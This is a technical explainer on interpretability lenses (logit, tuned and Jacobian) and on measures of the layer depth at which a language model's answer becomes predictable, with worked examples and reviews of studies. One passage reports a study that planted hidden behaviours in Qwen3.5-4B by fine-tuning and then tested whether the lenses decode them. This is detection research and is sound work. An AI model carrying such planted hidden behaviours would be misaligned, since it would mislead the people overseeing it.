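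Training recipes also differ between papers. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) uses the Muon optimizer, while the original lenses used stochastic gradient descent. Some researchers save effort by reusing a lens from a related model. Belrose and colleagues applied a lens trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. On web text, the transferred lens had at most 0.3 bits per byte more KL divergence than a lens trained on Vicuna itself, and on chat conversations they found no significant difference. At roughly four bytes per token, 0.3 bits per byte is more than one bit per token, which would be noticeable on a surprisal curve.

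The extra training that a tuned lens requires sometimes changes the results little. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) replaced the logit lens with a tuned lens on 100 yes-or-no questions and found no sign that the choice of lens had a significant effect, though this exploratory check used one random seed and only some of the layers. *LatentLens* (2026) applied both lenses to visual tokens, the vectors through which a language model takes in an image. Across four pairs of language model and image encoder, the tuned lens raised the share of interpretable readouts relative to the logit lens by 1.8 percentage points on one pair and lowered it on the other three.

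### Building the Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, designed the Jacobian lens to find concepts that a model could put into words, whether or not it is about to do so. They measure how changes to a hidden state affect the model's output, rather than fitting a map to that output.

Suppose one adds a tiny vector $\delta$ to the hidden state at position $t$ after layer $\ell$. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final state at position $t$ and, through attention, at later positions $t'$. For small enough changes, the effect on each final state is approximately linear, and a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes it:

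$$\text{change in } h_{L,t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta$$

This matrix is different for every prompt. In one context, a small push toward "spider" might make the model more likely to write "eight", and in another it might bring up "web". Gurnee and colleagues average over positions and over 1,000 prompts from text that resembles pretraining data, so that effects peculiar to one context mostly wash out:

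$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The readout multiplies a hidden state by this average and then applies the usual final steps:

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The logit lens is the case $J_\ell = I$. At the same position ($t' = t$), the residual stream carries the added vector straight to the end, so the Jacobian is the identity plus the later layers' responses to that vector. The logit lens keeps the identity and drops these responses. At later positions there is no direct path, so the whole effect comes through attention.

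*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) notes two details of the published code that the formula doesn't show. The code sums the effects on later positions instead of averaging them, and it skips the first 16 positions of each prompt, which attract a lot of attention and have atypical statistics. The sum may matter little, because normalization removes any constant factor in $J_\ell$, but skipping the positions can matter a great deal, as an experiment on GPT-2 showed. For each prompt, fitting takes one forward pass and one backward pass for each entry of the hidden state. After that, each readout takes only one extra matrix multiplication.

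Most of the results come from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are noisy and mostly uninterpretable. In the middle layers they often contain concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the output, and in the last few they switch to the next token. In one example, the model has to work out $3^2 - 2$ in its head while it copies a sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly on the wall". At the token "ook", the readout goes from "arithmetic" to "nine" and then "seven", before the final layers switch to "edly", which completes the word. The surprisal of "seven" would dip and then rise, while that of "edly" would stay high until near the end. Because the middle readouts contain the arithmetic, this late fall need not mean that the model worked out the next token late, although one might read it that way under the logit lens.

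*J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, compares the logit lens and the Jacobian lens on Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". Under the logit lens, the lower plotted layers give continuations such as "been" and "not", "spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29. Under the Jacobian lens, "Spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layers 22 to 24, before "legs" and "claws" replace it. This is a single prompt, but it shows the kind of intermediate step that the Jacobian lens is meant to find. Gurnee and colleagues still consider the logit lens quite useful. In their tests, it agrees closely with the Jacobian lens in the last several layers and captures much of the same structure in earlier layers, though less reliably.

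They are more critical of the tuned lens. They report that it tends to "skip ahead" to the output on prompts that require an unspoken intermediate step, and they find it less useful than the other two lenses for inspecting internal computation. They attribute this to its correlational training objective, which rewards any feature of the state that predicts the output, whether or not the state already contains the output.

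The spider prompt shows how this could happen. Suppose that at layer 22 the state encodes "spider" and "a number comes next", but the model hasn't yet retrieved the number of legs. A trained map can use the "number" feature to raise the scores of all number words, and the "spider" feature to raise the scores of words that are common in text about spiders. Both features raise the score of "eight", which may end up highest. The surprisal of "eight" would then be low at layer 22, although the model computes the answer only later. The Jacobian lens is less prone to this because "spider" has little to do with numbers in most contexts, so the average effect of the "spider" feature is mainly to make the model say "spider".

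The objection matters most when someone uses the curve to determine when a computation happens. Skipping ahead isn't a fault if the question is how early one can predict the model's output from its hidden state.

### A failed replication on GPT-2

In a small independent replication on GPT-2 in 2026, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at almost every layer. The replication's author fitted the Jacobian lens to GPT-2 Small on 30 sequences and checked, on 60 new prompts, how highly each readout ranked the token the model finally chose. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers. Its median rank for that token was in the thousands in the early layers and between about 5 and 38 in the last two, while the logit lens's stayed between 1 and 43 throughout. Refitting on 150 sequences made almost no difference. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence improved the Jacobian lens's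 average early-layer rank from 8,320 to 408, but the logit lens still did better at every layer. On GPT-2 Medium, the Jacobian lens roughly matched the logit lens at one of 23 layers and did worse at the rest.

For most layers, scoring the Jacobian lens on the next token is not a fair test. The lens is meant to show the concepts that middle layers may hold besides the next token, and on Claude the next token dominates its readout only near the end. If the lens gives "spider" while the model is about to write "eight", it fails the test even if the layer does hold the concept of a spider. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, so there was less for a Jacobian to correct. The disagreement between the two lenses in the last layers of GPT-2 Small is harder to explain, since they should nearly agree there.

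The replication also tested predictions up to five tokens further ahead, which seems closer to what the lens is for. The Jacobian lens again did worse, by 8 to 9 nats (about 12 to 13 bits) on the small model. This result is more serious, but the test still scores exact tokens at exact positions. Many of those tokens are commas and articles, and others depend on choices the model hasn't made yet. A readout can score well just by favoring common tokens. When the replication kept only the largest 1% of the entries in $J_\ell$, the Jacobian lens did better at 7 of the 11 layers, but it produced only nine different top tokens across all 60 prompts, all of them filler.

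A better test would use prompts that require a known but unstated intermediate step and measure how well each lens recovers that step. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, Ayonrinde and Lindsey use such prompts to fit a refinement called the J++-lens. One prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, and the readout should give "heart". The method sorts hidden states into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster, and gives most weight to the clusters whose readouts recover the intermediate step.

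Petrowitsch and colleagues tested both versions on another task. They planted hidden behaviors in the open model Qwen3.5-4B by fine-tuning it, extracted the directions in which the weights had changed, and checked whether each lens decoded these directions into a word that named the behavior. Compared with the logit lens, the Jacobian lens improved the word's median rank across layers in 10 of 12 settings. It rarely helped when they combined the layers into one ranking, because it raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers. The J++-lens improved the combined ranking in all 12 settings. So the correction for later layers carries useful information in at least one model of moderate size. But this experiment decoded changes to the weights rather than hidden states on a prompt, and neither it nor the replication measured how well the original lens recovers an unspoken step.

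### What the averaged Jacobian estimates

The Jacobian describes the effect of tiny changes, while the lens multiplies it by the entire hidden state. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, ask what justifies that jump. They treat the average of the present and future final states as a function $f(h)$ of the current state and compare two ways of approximating it with a straight line. One is the average slope, which is what the lens uses. The other is the slope of the least-squares line, the one that minimizes the squared error over the data:

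$$W^* = \text{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

A result by the statistician Charles Stein implies that the two are equal if $h$ has a Gaussian distribution. A one-dimensional example shows why the condition matters. Let $f(h) = h^3$, whose slope is $3h^2$. If $h$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the average slope is 3, and so is the least-squares slope, $\mathbb{E}[h^4]/\mathbb{E}[h^2] = 3$. If $h$ is always $+1$ or $-1$, with equal probability, the average slope is still 3, but the line that fits the two points has slope 1. The average slope then describes the function only near each point and overstates the change between them threefold.

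The lens therefore has two sources of error. The function may curve, so that no straight line fits it well, and the hidden states may be far from Gaussian, so that the average slope isn't the best one. Yan and colleagues measured both errors in Qwen3-8B and found that they shrink closer to the output, which would explain why the readouts are noisy in the first third of a model. The lens may also be less reliable for models with a few enormous entries in their hidden states, since such states are unlikely to be close to Gaussian.

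The Jacobian lens keeps a causal element that the tuned lens lacks, at least for small changes averaged over contexts. The equality between the average Jacobian and a least-squares slope assumes that the final state is a function of $h$ alone. In a transformer, the final state also depends on the hidden states at other positions, which are correlated with $h$ because they come from the same text. The slope from a regression on $h$ would include some of their influence, while a derivative with respect to $h$ holds them fixed.

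Yan and colleagues also used the squared size of the Jacobian for each pair of positions to measure how much that pair contributes to the average. A small share of the pairs accounts for most of the total, and more so in later layers. Many of these pairs link a position to itself or to the next few. Others involve a handful of positions that affect, or depend on, many others. The short-range links are especially strong in the later layers, which fits the switch to the next token there. Because of these links, the average over all future positions mostly reflects the near future. Using only the 10% to 20% of positions with the largest Jacobians made the lens better at finding intermediate concepts. Yan and colleagues also tried to separate near-term predictions from these concepts by masking pairs of positions, but failed because the two got better or worse together.

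### The same surprisal under three readouts

The readouts differ in where a curve starts. If the hidden state contains nothing useful about the next token, the tuned lens can do no better than give each word a probability close to its overall frequency. A word that makes up 1 in 10,000 tokens would then start near 13 bits, and one that makes up 1 in 20 would start near 4. The logit lens has no such reference point and can start far above the surprisal of a uniform guess. A curve that starts lower has less room to fall, so the total drop isn't comparable between readouts.

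Softmax turns the Jacobian lens's output into probabilities, but no step in building the lens fits them to how often words occur. A surprisal of 3 bits therefore doesn't mean that the model will output the word one time in eight. Gurnee and colleagues mostly report ranks, which are safer to interpret.

| Readout | Low surprisal for a target | High surprisal for a target |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | The state already favors the target in the coordinates of the output, or the lens is biased toward it | The answer isn't there, is there in other coordinates, or the lens is biased against it |
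| Tuned lens | An affine map can predict from the state that the model will favor the target | An affine map can't predict it, though the state may contain it in a more complicated form |
| Jacobian lens | States like this one tend, on average, to make the model say the target now or soon | Small changes to the state don't generally promote the target, even if it is the next token |

Suppose that for the spider prompt, "eight" has a surprisal of 12 bits under the logit lens at layer 22 and 2 bits under the tuned lens. The model may already have the answer in coordinates that the unembedding doesn't decode. Or it may have reached only "spider" and "a number comes next", and the tuned lens's trained map supplies "eight". If the Jacobian lens ranks "spider" high and "eight" low at that layer, the second explanation becomes more likely. To determine which is right, one would have to change the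 state at layer 22 and see how the answer changes.

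## Measures of the depth at which an answer becomes predictable

Researchers who compare thousands of prompts usually reduce each surprisal curve to a single number, the depth at which the answer becomes predictable. They do this in several ways, which can give quite different depths for the same curve.

### Five depths for one curve

In the invented six-layer model from earlier, the surprisal of the correct answer at readouts 0 to 6 was 16, 15, 12, 8, 3, 1 and 0.5 bits. Suppose the answer first becomes the top prediction at readout 4, where its probability is 1 in 8, and remains the top prediction at later readouts.

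Prediction depth is the earliest readout from which the top-ranked token no longer changes, so here it is 4. Requiring a surprisal of 1 bit or less, which means a probability of at least one half, is stricter, and the answer first meets this threshold at readout 5. Some answers never meet it, because a model's final probability for its top token can be only 0.3.

Another measure is the location of the largest single drop, which here is the 5 bits between readouts 3 and 4. Riccio and Maturo instead define a settling depth as the first point from which surprisal stays within 10% of the curve's range of its final value. The range here is 15.5 bits and a tenth of it is 1.55, so surprisal has to stay at or below 2.05 bits, which it does from readout 5.

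The measure that Riccio and Maturo themselves prefer is resolution depth, the average depth at which surprisal changes, with each layer weighted by the size of its change. For a model with $L$ layers and surprisal $S_i$ at readout $i$,

$$D = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{L} v_i\,|S_i - S_{i-1}|}{\sum_{i=1}^{L} |S_i - S_{i-1}|}, \qquad v_i = \frac{i - \frac{1}{2}}{L}$$

The depth $v_i$ is the midpoint of the step from one readout to the next, as a fraction of the whole network. For the example:

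| Step | Change (bits) | Midpoint | Change × midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 1/12 | 0.08 |
| 1 to 2 | 3 | 3/12 | 0.75 |
| 2 to 3 | 4 | 5/12 | 1.67 |
| 3 to 4 | 5 | 7/12 | 2.92 |
| 4 to 5 | 2 | 9/12 | 1.50 |
| 5 to 6 | 0.5 | 11/12 | 0.46 |
| Total | 15.5 | | 7.38 |

Dividing 7.38 by 15.5 gives a resolution depth of 0.48, just below readout 3. Resolution depth marks the center of the change in surprisal, whatever the final surprisal is. The answer need not be likely at that depth, and here its probability is still only about 1 in 256.

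If a curve only falls, resolution depth is also an area. Draw a box around the curve, from its starting value down to its final value and from the first readout to the last. $D$ is the share of the box that lies under the curve:

$$D = \frac{\bar S - S_L}{S_0 - S_L}$$

Here $\bar S$ is the average height of the curve, drawn with straight lines between readouts. In the example it is 7.875 bits, and (7.875 − 0.5)/15.5 is again 0.48. A large resolution depth therefore means surprisal stayed high through much of the network.

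Riccio and Maturo considered a simpler rule, the first depth at which a curve has completed 90% of its total change. In the example, 90% of the 15.5-bit change is 13.95 bits, and the curve passes that mark at readout 5. For a curve that only falls, this is the same as settling within 10% of the range. They rejected the rule because tuned-lens curves keep changing until the output. Across their ten models, the 90% point fell in the top fifth of the network for 60% to 89% of words, so it barely distinguishes between words. The median resolution depth was between 0.38 and 0.50, depending on the model, which leaves room for words to resolve earlier or later.

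Some of that late change may come from the lens. Riccio and Maturo used the publicly released tuned lenses, which a 2025 revision of the tuned-lens paper describes as severely undertrained. When the trained maps are poor, their predictions are further from the model's final output, and this gap appears in the curve as a larger change at the final step.

Other thresholds have had a similar problem. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) defines settling using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence that never exceeds 1 bit. A token settles at the first layer where the divergence from the final distribution falls below a fixed threshold, and it counts as a "deep-thinking token" if this happens late enough in the network. *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a version of this measure with a separate threshold for each architecture,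 and reports that the "deep" label applies to too many tokens to be informative by itself.

### Why the depths disagree

The five measures respond to different features of the curve. The table shows what happens to each when one thing about the example changes.

| Version of the example | Prediction depth | 1 bit or less | Largest drop | Within 10% | Resolution depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5 | 3 to 4 | 5 | 0.48 |
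| A rival has probability 0.2 at readout 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 to 4 | 5 | 0.48 |
| The curve starts at 26 bits | 4 | 5 | 0 to 1 | 4 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal rises to 5 bits at readout 5 | 4 | 6 | 3 to 4 | 6 | 0.57 |

A rival that briefly outranks the answer increases prediction depth but does not affect the other measures, because the answer's own surprisal is the same. A higher starting surprisal affects the three measures that depend on the size of the changes. This is common in practice. The logit-lens curves of GPT-2 and OPT start very high, so the first step can dominate both the largest drop and the resolution depth. Computing the measures from readout 1 onward is a sensible check.

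The last row shows the kind of bump that normalization can cause, in which the answer loses probability but stays in first place. Resolution depth counts both the rise in surprisal and the fall that follows, so the total change is 19.5 bits instead of 15.5. It also no longer equals the area under the curve, which is 0.52 of the box. Because the formula uses absolute changes, it ignores direction. A curve that rises by 1, 3, 4, 5, 2 and 0.5 bits has the same resolution depth as the original, even though the answer becomes less likely at each step.

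Prediction depth tracks the model's final answer, whereas Riccio and Maturo's resolution depth tracks the word that occurs in the text, so the two measures describe different tokens when the model is wrong.

It also matters whether a measure records the first or the last time a token crosses a threshold. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) plots both for the model's final choice, at several rank thresholds under the tuned lens. If a token takes first place at layer 5, loses it at layer 6 and regains it for good at layer 10, the first crossing is at layer 5 and the last, which is the prediction depth, is at layer 10. Such reversals aren't rare. In *Darkness Visible* (2026), which tested a 12-layer model on 204,800 tokens of text, the actual next token ranked first under the tuned lens in at least one readout for 47% of positions, but in the last readout for only 39%. So at about 8% of positions,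 the correct token reached first place and then lost it by the last readout.

Kongmanee (2025), in *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers*, measures how much revision an answer needs by the gap between the layer where the top token first matches the correct answer and the layer where it becomes final. GPT-2 received several documents and a question that one of them answered. On average, the gap was larger when the relevant document was in the middle than when it came first or last. Kongmanee takes this as a sign that the model needs more refinement for documents in the middle. But a noisy readout would also widen the gap, even without more revision by the model, because random fluctuations tend to make the first crossing earlier and the last crossing later.

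Papers that report how late tokens settle can be describing three different quantities. In *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026), the "settling layer" is the prediction depth, the layer from which the top token stays the same. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* defines "settling depth" by the divergence threshold, and Riccio and Maturo define it by the 10% rule on surprisal.

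### Prediction depth and how hard an example is

Prediction depth comes from research on image classifiers. In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) wanted to measure how much computation a trained network needs for a particular image. At each layer, they found the 30 training images with the most similar internal states and took their most common label. An image's prediction depth was the earliest layer at which this label matched the network's final class and kept matching it at every later layer. The method doesn't decode the middle layers' states with the network's output layer, so it avoids the biases of the logit lens. But it needs labeled examples of every class, which are hard to provide for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

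The measure passed some basic checks. Mean depth was lowest for Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothes) and highest for CIFAR100, which has 100 kinds of object, and depths for the same image were similar across training runs. Baldock and colleagues trained 250 networks on random subsets of the data. When a network's prediction for an image it had not trained on settled early, the prediction was more likely to be correct and to match those of the other networks. Low depth is better described as a sign of agreement than of correctness, because predictions for some images settled early on a class that was nearly always wrong, such as airplane for birds in flight against a blue sky.

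The depth at which an answer becomes predictable also depends on how the network was trained. Baldock and colleagues changed the training loss and the optimizer so that nothing encouraged a large gap between the top two logits. Correct labels then became recoverable only in the last layers. However, this network was only slightly more accurate than an untrained one, so the labels may have become recoverable late partly because it had learned so little.

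In the check most relevant to language models, they compared prediction depth with when the network learned each image during training. They recorded the "iteration learned", the training step from which the network's prediction for an image stayed the same as its final one. On average, images with a low prediction depth were learned early.

Belrose and colleagues repeated this test on a language model, with the tuned lens in place of the voting procedure. They used Pythia 12B because 143 evenly spaced checkpoints from its training are public. For each multiple-choice question, they found the checkpoint after which the model's top answer no longer changed, and the prediction depth in the finished model. The paper's text mentions twelve tasks, but its results table lists eleven. With the tuned lens, the rank correlation between the two quantities was positive on all eleven, from 0.16 on RTE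 (judging whether one text follows from another) to 0.66 on PiQA (everyday physical reasoning). The logit lens gave lower correlations on eight of the eleven, including negative ones on QNLI (−0.10) and QQP (−0.34).

This is decent evidence that tuned-lens depth measures something about the example and not only about the lens. The relationship is loose, though. By the squared correlations, one ranking accounts for 44% of the variation in the other on PiQA and about 2% on RTE.

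A leaning toward one answer could also produce a positive correlation, even if all the questions were equally hard. Suppose that on a yes-or-no task the model leans toward "yes" from early in training and from its early layers. Questions that it finally answers with "yes" would then count as both learned early and settled early, and questions that it answers with "no" would count as late on both measures. If the logit lens favored "no" in the middle layers, the correlation measured with it would instead be negative. This might have happened on QQP and QNLI, which have only two possible answers. On QNLI the model was right just 53% of the time, so it had learned little about the task by either measure. Computing the correlation separately for each final answer would show how much of it comes from such leanings.

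### What an untrained network does

In *Looking Beyond the Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2025) extended prediction depth to lower ranks by finding the layer from which the second-ranked token stays the same, then the third-ranked, and so on. The ranks tended to settle in order, starting with the first, in language, image and speech models. The same order appeared in a transformer with random weights. They interpret the order as a series of separate tasks, in which the model decides on the top token and then moves on to the second, although the order can also appear in a network that has learned nothing.

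The 2024 preprint of this work describes a test of the largest GPT-2 on 60,000 tokens of news text under the logit lens. The researchers scored the order in which places settled from −1 to 1, counting two places that settled at the same layer as out of order. The trained model scored 0.187 on average, and the same architecture with random weights scored 0.082. Both scores were significantly higher than those from randomly shuffled orders. Using the untrained network as the baseline instead of zero reduces the share of the ordering that seems to come from training from all of it to a little over half.

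Part of the order follows from the nature of a ranking. If tokens only swap places with their neighbors, every change in first place also changes second place, so second place cannot settle before first. The two can settle at the same layer, and the strict scoring accounts for those ties. Second place can also change through a swap with third, which leaves first place unchanged. The selection of tokens also contributes to the order, because the analysis kept only tokens whose first place settled in the lower 85% of the network and set no such limit for the other places. Both effects also occur with random weights, so the untrained network is a better baseline than a random shuffle.

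An untrained network can also produce a falling surprisal curve. Suppose that, leaving aside the embedding, each of 48 layers adds a random vector of the same length. Random vectors in 1,600 dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another, so the cosine between the hidden state after $n$ layers and the final one is about $\sqrt{n/48}$, which is 0.71 after 24 layers and 0.87 after 36. As the state approaches its final direction, the token that ends up ranked first will tend to rise through the ranking and its surprisal will tend to fall. The surprisal of the actual next word has no such reason to fall, because the random output doesn't favor that word.

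A claim about when a model settles on its final answer therefore needs the same measurement on the same architecture with random weights. This is easy with the logit lens. Riccio and Maturo did it for four untrained networks, but not with the tuned lens, because the released lenses exist only for trained models. They also shuffled the readouts below the last one and recomputed resolution depth, which tests whether a result depends on the order of the layers. They used both controls when testing whether resolution depth predicts human reading time.

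In the trained GPT-2, the depth at which a place settles carries some information about the quality of the prediction. When the model's first choice was wrong, its second choice was the correct word 32% of the time if second place had settled at least seven layers before the output, but only 17% of the time if it did not settle until the last layer.

### Smooth averages of abrupt curves

Most published figures show curves averaged over many prompts, and the average can have a very different shape from the individual curves. For example, in a six-layer model, the answer's surprisal might fall from 12 bits to 0 in a single layer on each of six prompts, with the drop at a different layer for each prompt. The average would then fall in a straight line, by 2 bits per layer. It would be the same if surprisal fell by 2 bits at every layer on all six prompts.

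Average resolution depth does not separate the two groups either, because it is 0.5 for both. Three other numbers do:

| | Each prompt drops at one layer | Each prompt falls steadily |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal at readout 3 | 12 bits on three prompts, 0 on three | 6 bits on all six |
| Largest single drop on each prompt | 12 bits | 2 bits |
| Range of resolution depths | 0.08 to 0.92 | 0.5 on all six |

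A figure that shows the spread at each layer, or a sample of individual curves, would reveal the difference immediately.

The accuracy figures in *Darkness Visible* show how abrupt changes can produce a smooth average. Under the tuned lens, the share of positions where the correct token ranks first rises from 3.5% at the embedding to 39.0% at the last layer, with no single layer adding much more than 6 percentage points. The correct token at any one position either ranks first or doesn't, but the average rises smoothly because different positions switch at different layers. These figures don't show that surprisal drops abruptly, since a token can take first place by a tiny margin.

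Ranks have the opposite problem and make gradual changes look abrupt. If one token's logit slowly rises past another's, the two still swap ranks at a single layer. Lioubashevski and colleagues argue that the sharp transitions they found count against the view that layers refine a prediction gradually. Changes in rank would be sharp whether or not that view is right, so they cannot settle the question, and the surprisal curves of individual prompts are better evidence.

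Studies of multiple-choice questions often average their measurements over questions. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) averages the probability of the model's final choice, but also computes a prediction depth for each question, which keeps the variation that the average hides. *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026), which argues that models commit to an answer at a particular layer, averages the ranks of the options over a dataset. An abrupt change in such an average is more informative than a smooth one, because it occurs only when the values for many questions change at about the same layer.

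Aligning the curves at their largest drops and then averaging them shows the typical shape of a drop. But even a curve made of random steps has a largest drop, so the aligned average will fall sharply at that point whether or not anything happened there. The fall is meaningful only if it is larger than the one that appears after shuffling the steps within each curve or replacing them with steps drawn from an untrained network. Shuffling doesn't change the size of the largest step, so in that comparison only the layers around the drop can differ.

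## How surprisal falls on facts, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions

Each layer of a transformer adds to the residual stream, so each might bring the model a little closer to its answer. This is the iterative inference hypothesis, in which the layers keep refining one representation instead of each building a new one. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of transformers that work on tables of data, traces the hypothesis to 2017 and 2018 papers on residual networks, whose layers also add to a running total. If the hypothesis holds, a typical layer should lower the surprisal of the right answer.

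### Whether each layer lowers surprisal

Suppose a layer changes each logit $z_j$ by a small amount $\Delta z_j$. Because surprisal is the log-sum-exp minus the target's logit, it changes by approximately

$$\Delta S \approx \sum_j p_j\,\Delta z_j - \Delta z_t$$

in nats. Surprisal therefore falls if the layer raises the target's logit by more than it raises the average logit, with each token weighted by its current probability. Say that after "every cloud has a silver" a readout gives "fish" a probability of 0.5 and "lining" 0.01. A layer that raises both logits by 0.1 and leaves the rest alone lowers the surprisal of "lining" by about 0.05 nats, even though "fish" stays exactly as far ahead of it. The hypothesis can thus hold at many layers in a row while the top guess stays wrong.

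In *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference*, Brothers, Tien and colleagues (2024) had GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, complete 330 English idioms with the last word removed. They used the logit lens to compute the surprisal of the missing word at every layer. The median surprisal fell at nearly every layer, both for the idioms the model completed correctly and for those it got wrong. For the correct ones, surprisal fell most in layers 20 to 38.

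The top guesses for single idioms change much less smoothly across layers than the medians do. After "every cloud has a silver", the top token was "fish" from layer 6 to layer 22 and "lining" from layer 23 onward. After "great minds think", it was "alike" at layer 21, "twice" at layer 22 and "alike" again at layer 23. After "pie in the", it went through "midst", "pudding", "mouth" and "pie" before changing to "sky" at layer 38. For the one-word prompt "never", the top token was "theless" for 35 layers and "mind" only at the last layer.

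The fall on idioms that the model got wrong is harder to interpret. The layers may have been moving toward the right word without enough depth to reach it, or the fall could come from the logit lens's bias against some words in early layers. Shuffling the answers among the idioms would separate the two explanations. If the surprisal of "lining" also fell steadily after "pie in the", much of the curve would be unrelated to the idiom. Brothers and colleagues also found that the hidden state's direction moved steadily closer to the embedding of the likely next word. Since GPT-2 uses one matrix for embedding and unembedding, this suggests that surprisal fell partly because the target's own logit rose, and not only because the logits of competing words fell. The shuffled control would be just as useful for this result.

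The shape of the curve can vary a lot between models. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues, 2026) applied the logit lens to three models of similar size: GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and RoBERTa, which fills in masked words. It used 3,085 unfinished sentences, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a", with about 52,000 completions that people had given. In all three models, popular completions were typically more probable than rare ones from the first layer on. In GPT-2 and RoBERTa the probabilities then changed sharply between the second-to-last layer and the last, while in Pythia they rose gradually. Yet the final probabilities of GPT-2 and Pythia were strongly correlated (0.92).

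Buxó-Lugo and colleagues note that GPT-2 and RoBERTa use the same matrix for input and output, while Pythia does not, and they think the geometry of Pythia's embeddings most likely explains its gradual curve. Three models are too few to establish this. A shared matrix can't be enough to produce a late jump by itself, because GPT-2 XL has one and its median curve on idioms fell through the middle layers. A normalization error in the code could also produce a late jump.

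Other evidence for iterative inference comes from removing parts of a model. *Is One Layer Enough?* cites several studies of self-repair, in which later layers partly make up for a missing earlier one, as expected if all the layers work on the same prediction. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with the stream itself in the Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 models. Layers in the second half contributed much less than those in the first, and skipping them had a much smaller effect. Answers can still appear late, because even a small addition can lower the answer's surprisal a lot if it points in the direction that the unembedding maps to that answer.

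### Early guesses that are only frequent words

The tuned lens gives common words a lower starting surprisal than rare ones, which can make a common answer look predictable early. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* cut Wikipedia passages off at random points and recorded the top-ranked token at each layer of four models. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens in English text made up more than 75% of the top guesses at the first layer but only 33% of the final predictions. By the last layer, the model had replaced almost 80% of those early guesses. The paper measured ranks here rather than surprisal, but token frequency also affects the depths read from a surprisal curve.

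Suppose a ten-layer model is tested on two answers, one that makes up 1 in 32 tokens of ordinary text and another that makes up 1 in 32,768. Under a lens that starts from word frequency, their surprisals start at 5 bits and 15 bits. Each layer lowers each answer's surprisal by 2 bits until it reaches 1 bit, where it stays.

| | Common answer | Rare answer |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal at the start | 5 bits | 15 bits |
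| First readout at 1 bit | 2 | 7 |
| Resolution depth | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Both measures place the common answer much earlier than the other one, although evidence for the two builds up at the same rate. If the answer is the most frequent token, it can rank first before any evidence has built up. Judging by the Pythia numbers, this seems to happen often. If about 20% of the first-layer guesses that are one of the ten most common tokens survive to the end, the surviving guesses cover roughly 15% of all positions, which is nearly half of the positions where the model's final prediction is one of those ten tokens.

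This complicates a result in the same paper about parts of speech. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank at about layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* interprets this as easy words needing less computation. That may well be true, but a lens that outputs "the" by default would produce the same ordering. Measuring the last crossing instead of the first doesn't remove the problem, because a correct default output never has to change. Comparing words of equal frequency would help, as would the correction based on unrelated prompts.

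It is less clear whether the frequent words come from the model or only from the lens. Under the logit lens, rare tokens dominate the same early layers, which the paper attributes to the logit lens decoding those layers badly. The paper checks the tuned lens in two ways. First, the tuned lens's average probability for each token is close to the model's final average, even in early layers. But its training objective pushes it toward those averages, so the match doesn't show that the hidden state contained frequency information. In the second, more convincing check, the researchers retrained the lens with the weight of "the" in the loss cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common top guess in early layers. This suggests that the preference for "the" comes from the hidden state, although the check covers only one token. In either case, "guess" describes the decoded distribution,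 which the model never outputs at that depth.

### Arithmetic

In arithmetic, the kind of answer is obvious long before the answer is. Surprisal separates the two neatly. If $C$ is a set of tokens that contains the target $t$, then

$$S(t) = -\log P(C) - \log P(t \mid C)$$

The first term is the surprisal of getting any token in $C$, and the second is the surprisal of the target given that the token is in $C$. GPT-NeoX-20B has a single token for each whole number from 0 to 520. Its vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the right sum has a surprisal of 15.6 bits under a uniform guess. Narrowing the field to those 521 numbers removes 6.6 bits, and choosing the right one removes the other 9.

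In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) gave this model prompts such as "Please calculate 306 + 136 =" and decoded its states with the logit lens, reporting probabilities and ranks. The total probability on numbers rose sharply at about layer 9 of 44, but these numbers were mostly unrelated to the right sum. When both operands and the sum were below 100, the right sum emerged from layer 26 and ranked first from about layer 32 to 34. For sums up to 520, it emerged at layers 35 to 40, and its probability and rank improved sharply at the last layer.

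Baeumel and colleagues conclude that harder problems take more layers. But small sums also appear more often in training text than larger ones, so the model could have memorized more of them. For the larger sums, the top token was reliably a number only at the last layer. So even the first term of the surprisal, which only concerns whether the answer is a number, hadn't finished falling before then.

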